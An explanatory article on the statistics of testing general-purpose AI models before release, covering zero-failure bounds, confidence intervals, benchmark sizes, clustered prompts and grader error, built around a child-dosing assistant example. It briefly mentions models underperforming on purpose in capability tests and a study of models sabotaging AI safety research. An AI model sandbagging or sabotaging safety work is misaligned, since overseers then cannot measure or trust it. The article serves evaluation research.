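# Unbounded input spaces and the limits of finite testing for general-purpose AI models

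## Why can a general-purpose model not be checked like a drug batch?

A general-purpose AI model is one that its developer offers for open-ended use rather than for one fixed task. Most are large language models, which take in text (and often images) and write a reply. People use the same model to draft letters, write software, ask about a child's fever or operate other programs. Before release, the developer tests the model by giving it a set of inputs and counting the unacceptable outputs. That set is finite, and users will send the model inputs that nobody tested. Any claim about the model's safety before release is therefore an inference from a sample.

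Other industries routinely draw conclusions about a large whole from a small sample. A drug manufacturer cannot measure the contents of every tablet, because measuring a tablet destroys it, so it tests a sample and sells the rest of the batch. This example illustrates the conditions that must hold before a small sample can represent a large whole.

### What lets a few tablets stand for a batch

The usual American test of whether tablets carry equal doses is USP's *〈905〉 Uniformity of Dosage Units* (2023), a chapter of the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets public standards for medicines. The laboratory sets aside at least 30 tablets and measures the drug content of 10, each as a percentage of the labelled amount. It then calculates an "acceptance value" by taking how far the average falls outside a band (normally 98.5% to 101.5% of the labelled amount) and adding 2.4 times the standard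 deviation, a measure of spread. A value of 15.0 or less passes. Otherwise the laboratory measures another 20 tablets and recalculates the value for all 30 with a multiplier of 2.0. The sample then passes only if the value is at most 15.0 and no tablet is more than 25% away from the reference value. In a worked example in USP's *FAQs*, 30 tablets have an acceptance value of 14.94 but fail because one contains 73.80% of the labelled dose, below the minimum of 73.875%.

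Ten or thirty tablets would be weak evidence on their own. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns in *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Regulations* that the procedure is "not a statistical sampling plan" and that manufacturers should not extrapolate its results to larger populations. The inference to the whole batch depends on manufacturing controls outside the test. Federal drug regulations (eCFR, *§ 210.3 Definitions*) define a batch as a quantity of material intended to have uniform character and made under a single manufacturing order in the same cycle. The manufacturer has to show that it mixed the powder well, and FDA recommends analyzing repeated samples from various locations in the blender to reveal any badly mixed areas.

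The manufacturer also knows in advance what to look for. FDA's *Q6A Specifications* (2000) defines a specification as a list of tests with their procedures and limits, which the manufacturer justifies and the regulator approves. For a tablet, the tests cover the drug's identity, strength and impurities, and usually how fast it dissolves. Under eCFR's *§ 211.165 Testing and release for distribution*, each batch must meet its specifications and statistical quality control criteria before the manufacturer may release it.

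Blending makes the tablets in a drug batch much alike, and the manufacturer has evidence of this beyond the ten tablets tested. Testing a language model means sampling individual uses, each consisting of one input and the output that follows, and no production step makes one use resemble the next. Nobody has a complete list of the ways an output could be bad, either.

### How many inputs there are

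Suppose a parent asks a chat assistant how much ibuprofen a four-year-old can have. The question is one point in the model's input space, which is the set of everything the model could receive, including prompts, documents, earlier turns of a conversation, and results from other software the model calls.

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, to use a round number, there are 100,000 possible prompts of one token, 10^10 of two tokens, and (10^5)^20 = 10^100 of exactly 20 tokens, about the length of the parent's question with the child's weight added. A machine running a billion tests a second since the beginning of the universe would have tried around 4 × 10^26 of these 20-token prompts.

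Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, but even the sensible ones are too many to test. With only ten sensible choices at each of the 20 positions, there would still be 10^20 prompts, and the same machine would need about 3,000 years to test them all.

Twenty tokens is also very short. According to OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra*, a request to that model can contain up to 922,000 tokens of input, and the model accepts images as well as text. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a context window, the total amount of material a model can handle at once, of a million tokens. With the same round vocabulary size, there are 10^4,610,000 possible text inputs of 922,000 tokens. Users do send long inputs. The parent may have been chatting for an hour about the child's other medicines, or may paste in a discharge letter from the hospital. If the assistant can search the web, it also reads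 pages written by people unknown to both the parent and the developer. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines an input as whatever sets the context for a session, such as a task, the beginning of a prompt or the state of the environment in which the system works. The context limit makes the input space finite, but it is unbounded in practice because no testing budget covers a noticeable fraction of it.

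One correct answer to an input does not show that the model will always answer it correctly, either. A language model typically computes a probability for each possible next token and then draws one at random, so the same question about a drug dose can get a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on another. Tools add more randomness, since a web search may return different pages. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) therefore estimates a probability of failure for each prompt from repeated sampling, using 9,000 outputs per model from 90 prompts.

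Similar inputs can also produce very different behavior, which is probably the biggest difference between a model and a batch of tablets. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used another model to write 25 rewordings of harmful queries and compared the probability of a harmful output before and after rewording. Rewordings that kept the meaning could shift that probability by several orders of magnitude. A good answer to "how much ibuprofen can I give my four-year-old" is therefore some evidence about the answer to "ibuprofen dose, 4 yr, 16 kg?", but nobody has established how much, in the way that a drug manufacturer establishes that its powder is well mixed.

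### Failures, graders and mixes of inputs

A failure is an output or action that meets a stated description of unacceptable behavior. For the ibuprofen assistant, the description might be that the answer names a dose above the maximum on the product label for a child of that age and weight. Under this description, refusals to answer and doses too small to work are not failures, though someone else might reasonably count both. Such choices can reverse a comparison between models, depending on whether gibberish or an output that does not refuse counts as a failure. In *Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of outputs and Google's Gemma produced almost none, but Gemma had a substantially higher rate of outputs that did not refuse, 14.14%.

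The grader is the person, rule or model that applies the description to each output. A pharmacist could read the assistant's answers, or a short program could compare the number in each answer with a table of maximum doses. Large tests mostly need another AI model as the grader. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used a language model with a fixed set of instructions for each kind of misbehavior. They note that their reported rates come from this procedure, which may be imperfect. If the grader overlooks doses given in teaspoons, the measured rate falls even though the children are no safer.

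The failure rate is the probability of a failure on one use, for a stated mix of inputs. Without the mix, the number has no meaning. The test distribution is the mix from which the tester draws test cases. Here it might consist of questions that a pharmacist wrote in clear English, always with the child's weight. The deployment distribution is the mix that the model receives in real use. It includes misspelled questions, questions that leave out the weight, questions in Polish, and a photograph of a bottle from another country with a different concentration. The same assistant could have two correct failure rates for excessive doses, one in 10,000 on the pharmacist's questions and one in 50 on the questions parents send.

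A medical model can answer competently in the language it was tested in and less reliably in another. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) tested six models, all of which answered clinical questions competently in English, but among those below the frontier tier, that competence did not carry over reliably to a second language. The study covered only one language pair and 128 responses, so it is better evidence that the gap exists than of its usual size. Its description of the resulting safety claim as "not false so much as inapplicable" fits the general problem. The researchers add that the people running the English test would have had no way to notice the gap.

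### Three claims that a tester might make

"The assistant is safe for dosing questions" could mean at least three things, and they need different kinds of evidence.

The most modest claim is about the average rate of failure on one mix of questions. For example, a tester might claim that fewer than one in 1,000 answers to the dosing questions parents sent last month names an excessive dose. To support this, the tester needs a random sample from that mix and a trustworthy grader. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) stress in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that random, independent sampling alone makes the inference valid, so the tester does not need to know how the model works. The claim covers only the mix that the tester sampled, and it permits failures. At a rate of one in 1,000, a million questions would produce about 1,000 answers that name an excessive dose.

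A regulator might want the same limit to hold for many mixes of inputs, such as those from Polish speakers, parents of infants, or people who send photographs. An overall average can conceal a bad result in any of these groups. If 1% of questions are in Polish and the assistant fails on a fifth of them, those failures add only 0.2 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The tester could draw a separate sample for each mix, but the amount of testing rises with the number of mixes. Wu and colleagues show that if the mixes share many inputs and the tester knows how they overlap, the tester can instead draw one common sample and reweight the results for each mix. If the mixes share no inputs, there is generally no such saving. Both methods require the tester to specify the mixes, and a new group of users with new habits may not fit any of them.

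A worst-case claim is that no input in a stated set causes a failure, which is more than drug regulators require a test of ten tablets to show. For the assistant, this would mean that no wording, language, pasted letter or earlier conversation leads it to name an excessive dose. Random sampling is the wrong kind of evidence for this claim, because a model could behave perfectly on every tested input and still fail on an untested one. The tester also needs to know how the model's structure ties the untested inputs to the tested ones. For an adding circuit, an engineer can reason from the wiring to every possible sum. Black-box testing doesn't allow such reasoning, because the tester sees only inputs and outputs.

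### Why a larger space does not make the average harder to estimate

For a single mix of inputs, a few thousand tests can provide evidence about a failure rate even when there are something like 10^100 possible inputs. Opinion polls work the same way. A pollster who questions 1,000 randomly chosen voters can estimate support for a proposal to within about three percentage points, and the margin is practically the same in a country of five million voters as in one of 300 million. Each interview is a draw with some fixed chance of a yes, so the number of people the pollster did not call does not enter the calculation.

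Tests of a model work the same way. If the tester draws at random from the mix of questions parents ask, each test has the same chance of showing a failure, and the precision of the estimate depends on the number of tests. A margin of three percentage points would be far too coarse for excessive doses. A finer estimate needs more tests, but the number needed doesn't grow with the size of the input space. The same is true of the zero-failure bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with a set of tests that showed no failures.

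The size of the input space first causes problems when a tester chooses the mix of inputs to test. A tester could draw 20-token strings uniformly from all 10^100 and get a precise failure rate for gibberish, but the sample would contain no questions about ibuprofen. According to Li and colleagues, ordinary software testing typically aims to cover a program's inputs and outputs evenly, while AI testing aims to cover the way people will use the system. A pollster can start from an electoral roll, but before a model's release nobody has a comparable list of the inputs users will send. The more varied those inputs can be, the more ways the test mix can miss them.

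The nearest substitute is a record of past use. Williams and colleagues took conversations that users had held with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. They argue that if the sample is representative, coverage depends mostly on simulating enough conversations and having an audit sensitive enough to find the misbehavior in them. This works to the extent that future users resemble past ones. It still yields an average, so it cannot rule out rare misbehavior, just as a poll of 1,000 voters can show that few people in a country hold an opinion but not that nobody does.

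## What does a test with no failures show?

Suppose a pharmacist asks the ibuprofen assistant 520 dosing questions and finds no excessive dose in any answer. The observed failure rate is zero, but this doesn't show that the true rate is zero. An assistant that names an excessive dose once in every 1,000 answers, on average, would pass the same test more often than not. The result does make high failure rates implausible, and a short calculation shows how high a rate has to be for that to hold.

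### The rule of three

If the assistant's failure rate is p, it passes a randomly drawn question with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, meaning that one result would not help someone who already knew p predict another, the probabilities multiply, and the assistant passes all n questions with probability (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 1%, it would pass 100 questions 37% of the time and 299 questions just under 5% of the time.

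Testers usually take 5% as the point at which a clean run becomes too unlikely to put down to luck. The failure rate that gives exactly this probability solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The zero-failure bound at 95% confidence is the failure rate p at which n tests have a 5% chance of producing no failures, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Any higher rate would make a clean run less likely. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

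Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. No patient in any series had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel, but the upper limits on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on how many patients the surgeons had treated. Even for a sample of 20 patients, the rule gives an upper limit of 15%, close to the 14% given by the exact formula.

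For the pharmacist's 520 questions, the bound is 0.57%, or about one excessive dose in 174 answers. She would have needed only 299 clean answers to support a limit of 1%. A limit of 0.1% takes 2,995, and a limit of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. Each tenfold reduction in the limit requires about ten times as many tests. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 1.5 times as many, because it replaces the 3 in the shortcut with 4.6.

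### What the bound covers

The 95% means that a tester who uses this method on many models will set the bound below the true failure rate at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a particular model's failure rate lies below the bound. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which uses the same formula for the false alarms of a program that looks for AI-written text, warns against this misreading and against taking the bound as a prediction that no errors will occur in use. After 2,995 tests without a failure, a rate of about one failure per 1,000 uses is still compatible with the evidence. At that rate, an assistant that answers 50,000 dosing questions a day would recommend about 50 excessive doses a day.

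The calculation also assumes that the tester fixed the number of tests in advance and that the prompts are not near-copies of each other. It applies only to the system as tested. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, sampled a model's replies to one fixed prompt at two settings of its temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. They saw no harmful replies at 0.7 and four at 1.0. If a developer tested at the lower setting and released at the higher one, the bound would be valid for the tested setting but would not cover the released product. Repeated sampling of one prompt also bounds the failure rate only for that prompt.

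If the grader misses some failures, the upper limit on the failure rate must be higher. For example, if it catches only half of the excessive doses, 2,995 tests with no reported failures support a limit of 0.2%, twice what the formula gives. Such misses are hard to detect when a test finds no failures, because there are none to try the grader on. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) had this problem when it tested whether models working as research assistants in an AI company would sabotage its safety research. It used language models as graders but found no confirmed sabotage, which left little to tune the graders against, so it relied on people reading the transcripts for the sabotage results.

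### When some of the tests fail

If the pharmacist finds one excessive dose among her 520 answers, she needs a more general formula. The usual one is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which two statisticians of those names published in 1934. To get the upper limit after k failures in n tests, she adds up the probabilities of seeing 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k failures, and finds the failure rate at which the sum equals 5%:

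Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n tests fail. When k = 0, only the term (1 − p)^n remains, so the formula reduces to the zero-failure bound. One failure in 520 tests raises the limit from 0.57% to 0.91%, and two failures raise it to about 1.2%. To claim a limit of 0.1% with one failure, she would need about 4,740 tests instead of the 2,995 needed with no failures.

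A two-sided 95% interval also gives a lower limit, with at most a 2.5% chance of error on each side. In 2023 Anthropic reported that its model Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the 95% interval for that result as 0.33% to 3.09% of prompts. After a test with no failures, the lower limit is always zero. The two-sided upper limit is somewhat higher than the one-sided one (0.71% for 520 tests), so a report should state which version it uses.

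The Clopper-Pearson interval is exact in the sense that its confidence never drops below the stated level, whatever the true rate. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, explains that the actual confidence of a 95% interval is often noticeably higher than 95%, so the interval is wider than the best approximate ones, or needs more tests to reach the same width. Some regulators require the exact interval anyway. The approximation in most introductory textbooks, the observed rate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, is useless when there are no failures, because the standard error is then zero and the interval shrinks to the single value 0%.

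A test plan that allows no failures will also reject many good models. With a limit of 1% and 299 tests, a model with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once. To pass such models reliably, a tester has to run more tests and allow a few failures, using the Clopper-Pearson formula to calculate how many.

### Clean tests as evidence between two rates

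Kaur starts from the probability that a model with a given failure rate p passes a test with no failures, which she calls the false-certification probability. It is again (1 − p)^n, now with p held fixed.

| True failure rate | 250 tests | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
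| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A test with no failures is strong evidence that a model is good only if a bad model would probably have failed at least once. Kaur compares an elevated failure rate with an acceptable one, which is half as high in her main examples. She divides the probability of the result at the elevated rate by its probability at the acceptable rate to get the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and the further the ratio falls below 1, the more the result favors the acceptable rate. For n trials with no failures, the ratio is [(1 − elevated rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]^n.

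Suppose the pharmacist initially thinks the two rates are equally likely. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, her 520 clean answers have a likelihood ratio of 0.07, and her belief in the elevated rate should drop from 50% to about 7%. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77 and her belief should drop only to 44%. If they are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000, it should drop only to 49.9%, so the test barely helps her tell which rate is right.

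If the elevated rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, a single failure in 520 tests has a likelihood ratio of 1.54. It raises her belief in the elevated rate from 50% to 61%, a bigger change than the clean result produced. As the rates get smaller, the clean result approaches no evidence, while the single failure approaches a doubling of the odds. At higher rates, the clean result is the stronger evidence. Kaur finds that the two are equally strong at an elevated rate of about 0.69/n when the acceptable rate is half of it. For 520 tests this is 0.133%, and for 100,000 tests it is about 7 in a million.

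Above that crossing point, a clean result is stronger evidence than one observed failure, and Kaur puts it at 1.4 times as strong when the elevated rate is 1%. At that rate, a model should produce about five failures in 520 tests, so a single failure is itself evidence for the lower rate. Kaur notes that a single failure starts to favor the lower rate at twice the crossing point. For 520 tests, a clean result therefore outweighs a failure that favors the elevated rate only when the elevated rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

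A reproduced failure also shows that the model is capable of that failure, which this comparison does not cover. One reproduced excessive dose refutes the worst-case claim.

### What a prior adds

A likelihood ratio determines how far a test result should move a belief from its starting point, called the prior. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

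Suppose the pharmacist's prior gives a 25% chance each to failure rates of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. After 520 answers with no failures, the chances become 0.2%, 23%, 37% and 39%. The test has practically eliminated the highest rate, but it has barely changed the odds between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, because a model at either rate would nearly always pass. If she can tolerate 1 in 100,000 but not 1 in 10,000, her judgment of whether the model is acceptable still depends almost entirely on her prior.

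*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much the choice of prior can affect the estimated risk. In an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, an old X-ray contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the risk of the old agent. Winkler and colleagues instead start from a prior centered on the old agent's risk, with a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the average estimate is 0.022% and the 95% limit is 0.11%.

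The arithmetic is simple if the prior is a beta distribution. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior carries as much information as having already seen *a* failures in *a* + *b* trials, and *n* trials without a failure turn it into Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*). In the contrast-agent example, the prior is equivalent to 0.042 reactions in 28 patients. The 167 cases without a reaction add nothing to the 0.042, so the final estimate is very sensitive to a number the analyst chose.

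Choosing a supposedly neutral prior doesn't remove the problem. A prior that makes every failure rate from 0% to 100% equally likely gives a 95% limit of about 3/(n + 1), nearly the same as the rule of three. But it also implies, before any testing, a 50% chance that the ibuprofen assistant names an excessive dose in more than half of its answers, which nobody who had tried it would believe. Winkler and colleagues found that other priors commonly used as neutral can push the limit arbitrarily close to zero. They recommend using a prior that reflects what people know, and reporting the whole resulting distribution instead of only an upper limit.

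They also show that a high estimate is not always the cautious one. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for certain metabolic disorders in a screening program, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three limit as the false-alarm rate overstated that rate and made a real illness look less likely. Her estimated chance of having the disorder was about 2% with that limit, compared with about 5% with the average estimate from a prior based on expert advice.

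Kaur calculates the likelihood ratio required for release from the prior odds and how bad each error would be. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the tester should release only when the likelihood ratio is at most 1 / (L × prior odds of the elevated rate). With L = 100 and even prior odds, the ratio has to fall to 0.01. When the elevated rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, that takes 9,204 clean tests. If the prior odds of the elevated rate are 1 to 10, half as many tests are enough, and at 1 to 100 the rule allows release without any tests.

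This is a good reason to make the prior explicit, and a reason for a regulator to be wary of a prior the developer chose. In the contrast-agent example, a comparable product had a known record. A developer can similarly cite the previous version of its model, but the two versions may fail on different inputs. The zero-failure bound is a cruder summary, but people who disagree about the prior can still agree on it.

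### Which claims the public test suites can support

Kaur's "claims ladder" lists how many failure-free tests are needed to support various claims. The columns give the elevated failure rate that worries the tester, and the acceptable rate is again half that.

| Claim | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failure rate has some upper limit at 95% confidence | any number | any number | any number | any number |
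| The odds of the elevated rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model at the elevated rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds of the elevated rate fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds of the elevated rate fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The first row is easy to satisfy because even ten clean tests give an upper limit on the failure rate, though a high one. With 520 clean tests, the limit is still 1 in 174, far too high for someone worried about failures at a rate of 1 in 10,000. Kaur argues that developers should publish this limit instead of stating that they observed no harmful outputs.

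She then applied the calculation to eight widely used public test suites. AdvBench, one of the most cited, has 520 prompts. HarmBench has 400, StrongREJECT has 313, and SafetyBench, the largest of the eight, has 2,100 in the version she used. Seven of the eight are large enough that a model with a 1% failure rate would pass without a failure less than 5% of the time. None is large enough to meet that 5% standard for a failure rate of 0.1%. A model with that rate would pass AdvBench without a failure 59.4% of the time and StrongREJECT 73.1% of the time. For a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, even SafetyBench would have to be more than 140 times larger to meet the standard.

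The suites do worse at comparing two models. Kaur simulated tests of one model with a failure rate of 1% and another with 0.5%, and counted how often a standard statistical test detected the difference. The detection rate ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, which has 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench. Detecting the difference 80% of the time would take about 3,679 prompts for each model. A suite that is large enough to put a useful limit on one model's failure rate can therefore be too small to show that a new version fails half as often as the old one.

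These numbers depend only on the size of each suite. Kaur assumed failure rates based on published estimates and applied the same ones to every suite. She also held the grader fixed, although a stricter grader would count more outputs as failures and could move a kind of harm from the rare columns of the table to the common ones. The suites also measure different things. XSTest uses safe prompts to measure how often a model refuses without good reason, while SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety. Her audit therefore cannot rank the suites by quality. Its broad finding is that they are big enough to detect failures at 1 in 100 but far too small for those at 1 in 10,000. This follows from the arithmetic and should hold for any suites of these sizes.

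She also concludes that no practical suite can certify against the rarest failures, but this assumes a limit of 100,000 independent tests. If the elevated failure rate in question is below about 1.4 in 100,000, passing every test does not even halve the odds that the model has it. Doubling the number of tests would halve this threshold. The calculation applies to fixed sets of prompts, and a skilled search for failures can yield more evidence per attempt. It also does not address whether the prompts resemble what users send.

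Outsiders often lack the numbers they need to calculate what a test shows about a model's failure rate. In nine public reports on models released between 2023 and 2025, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of tests.

### Claims that a dangerous capability is absent

Developers also use tests with no failures to argue that a model cannot do something dangerous, such as break into a well-defended computer network. Here, a "failure" means that the model succeeds at the task. A few successes are enough to show that a model has a capability. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026) set out what it takes to show that a model lacks one in their ICML workshop paper, *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*

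A tester can treat the claim that a model lacks a capability as a one-sided hypothesis test. The tester first picks a threshold, the success rate at which the capability would matter for policy. The tester then assumes that the model succeeds at least that often, and may reject this assumption only if the observed number of successes would be improbably low at the threshold rate. The burden of proof therefore lies with whoever claims that the capability is absent. If the model never succeeds, the tester needs as many attempts as for the zero-failure bound, which is 29 for a threshold of 10% and 299 for 1%.

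Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that, by this standard, several widely cited evaluations reporting that a capability was absent are statistically underpowered, with too few trials for the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims implied. This can easily happen when each attempt is expensive. For example, a model that succeeds at a long hacking task one time in eight would fail twenty attempts in a row about 7% of the time, even though twenty failures may look like convincing evidence that it lacks the capability.

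They also propose a sequential version, in which the tester checks the evidence as it comes in and stops once it is strong enough. This version gives the same guarantees and needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

Testing for many capabilities at once requires more trials. If a model has exactly the threshold success rate on each of 20 tasks, and each test has a 5% chance of missing this, the tester should expect one false all-clear on average. The simplest correction, which Bukkapatnam and Karuturi include, divides the permitted error among the tests. With ten capabilities and a threshold of 1%, each capability needs 528 clean trials instead of 299. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form. When a tester looks for M kinds of event in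 each of n trials, an upper limit on probability that holds simultaneously for each unseen kind is about ln(M/0.05)/n. The number of trials needed grows slowly with M, and even 1,000 kinds only raise the 3 in the rule of three to about 10. But Colombi and colleagues prove that if the number of possible kinds is unlimited, no useful limit can depend on the number of trials alone, so the tester has to use the pattern of what did turn up. If nothing turned up, she can treat all the kinds as one combined failure and apply the ordinary rule of three, provided that her grader would have recognized each of them.

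A model may also fail at a task because the testers gave it poor instructions or tools, or because it underperformed on purpose. More trials of the same kind would not reveal either problem. When UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, argues from failed tasks that a model lacks a capability, it therefore also explains why the evaluation was good enough, including evidence that the testers followed best practice for dealing with both problems. It considers this argument good for models with low enough capabilities, but says that confidence in it should fall as test results approach the level at which a model would need stronger safeguards.

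## When do a thousand prompts count for less than a thousand tests?

If the ibuprofen assistant answers 1,000 questions without naming an excessive dose, the zero-failure bound puts its failure rate below 0.3%. Tests of language models often violate the assumptions behind that figure, and the evidence then supports only a higher limit, sometimes several times higher.

### Questions that fail together

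A pharmacist without time to write 1,000 different questions might write 40 and have a language model produce 25 versions of each. If the assistant mishandles one version of a question, it will probably mishandle some of the others, so the pharmacist learns less from 25 versions of one question than from 25 unrelated questions. Kaur points out that many public test suites also draw their prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrases.

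Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of prompts in each cluster, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. ρ is 0 if those results are no more alike than results from different clusters, and 1 if all the prompts in a cluster always pass or fail together. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With clusters of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so 1,000 prompts have an effective sample size of about 294. With a correlation of 1, the effective sample size is 40, one for each question the pharmacist wrote.

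For 294 tests, the rule of three gives a limit of 1.0% instead of 0.3%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide, because the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the chance of a clean run. She recommends reporting the exact interval for the nominal number of prompts and one from a model that lets the failure rate vary between clusters, such as the beta-binomial. For the pharmacist's 40 clusters, a beta-binomial model with the same correlation gives a limit of about 0.6%. But a clean test has no failures from which to estimate the correlation, so she has to assume a value or take one from a test in which some answers failed.

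A thousand prompts count for less than a thousand tests when they come from choosing 40 questions and making near-copies of each. Near-copies that turn up by chance in a random sample of real questions do no harm, because each is a separate draw from the mix.

Sampling several responses to each prompt also creates clusters. Kaur's example is the 4 harmful results on 328 prompts in Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, so they scored 1,640 responses but reported a count of prompts. The failure rate per response, which is more relevant to users, can't be calculated from the card. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, there were between 4 and 20 bad responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. According to the card, one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of the sampled responses, which suggests that responses to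 the same prompt were strongly correlated.

### Clean in three tries

Most safety suites sample each prompt only once or a few times. This is an efficient way to estimate the average failure rate across prompts, because 1,000 prompts with one response each give a more precise estimate than 100 prompts with ten. But it shows little about any particular prompt. After one clean response, the 95% upper confidence limit on that prompt's failure rate is 95%. After three it is 63%, and after ten it is 26%.

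*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) compared running each prompt a few times with running it many times. The prompts came from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety suite organized by type of risk, with five prompts from each category. The paper gives the total as about 225 prompts, but a longer account, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, gives it as 90. The four models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-20B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Google's Gemma 3N E4B, all much less capable than today's best models.

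In the first round, each model answered each prompt three times at temperature zero, the setting with the least randomness. No failures appeared in 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs. Broadwater then sampled the same prompts 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Prompts that had looked safe often produced failures in some runs, and on some of these prompts a model refused in one run and complied in the next. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate settled only after 20 to 50 samples.

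Broadwater concludes that shallow testing systematically underestimates risk. In the longer account, Gemma and GPT-OSS scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1 in the shallow round, but 19.5% and 7.8% of their responses failed in the deep one. Sampling depth alone can't explain this gap, because the expected average failure rate over a fixed set of prompts is the same whether the tester samples each prompt three times or 100. Some of the gap comes from the scoring, because the kind of response that got half marks in the shallow round counted as a failure to refuse in the deep one. Even with half marks for those responses, Gemma would score only about 0.88 in the deep round, so something else probably differed between the rounds.

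A larger follow-up, *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026), separates the two effects. It gave 5,694 prompts to Qwen and Gemma, five times each in one run and 150 times each in another. Qwen's average failure rate was nearly the same in both runs, 7.50% and 7.54%, but the number of prompts on which it failed at least once doubled from 771 to 1,554. Gemma's average stayed at 0.63% while its count of failing prompts rose from 84 to 290. Five samples per prompt were enough to estimate the average but missed about half or more of the prompts that could fail. A prompt that fails once in 50 tries on average will pass all five tries about 90% of the time, but all 150 only about 5% of the time.

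This matters most when someone sends the same prompt repeatedly, such as an attacker retrying or a company with a fixed prompt built into its product. The follow-up also found direct evidence that similar prompts fail together. Among the prompts that Qwen had passed five times, the 10% most similar to known failures were 2.4 times as likely as average to fail in the longer test run.

### When the grader is wrong

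A grader can miss a failure or raise a false alarm. Let p be the true failure rate, r the share of failures that the grader catches (its recall), and f the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. The measured failure rate then has an expected value of

r × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose the assistant names an excessive dose in 1 of every 100,000 answers, and the grader catches every one but also flags 0.1% of acceptable answers. A million answers would contain about 10 excessive doses and produce about 1,000 false alarms, so the measured rate would be about 0.101%, roughly a hundred times the true rate. An assistant that never failed would also produce about 1,000 flags, and that number would typically vary by chance by about 30 in either direction, so you couldn't tell from the total whether it included the 10 real failures. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with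 ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that false alarms generally distort the measured rate of a rare violation more than misses do.

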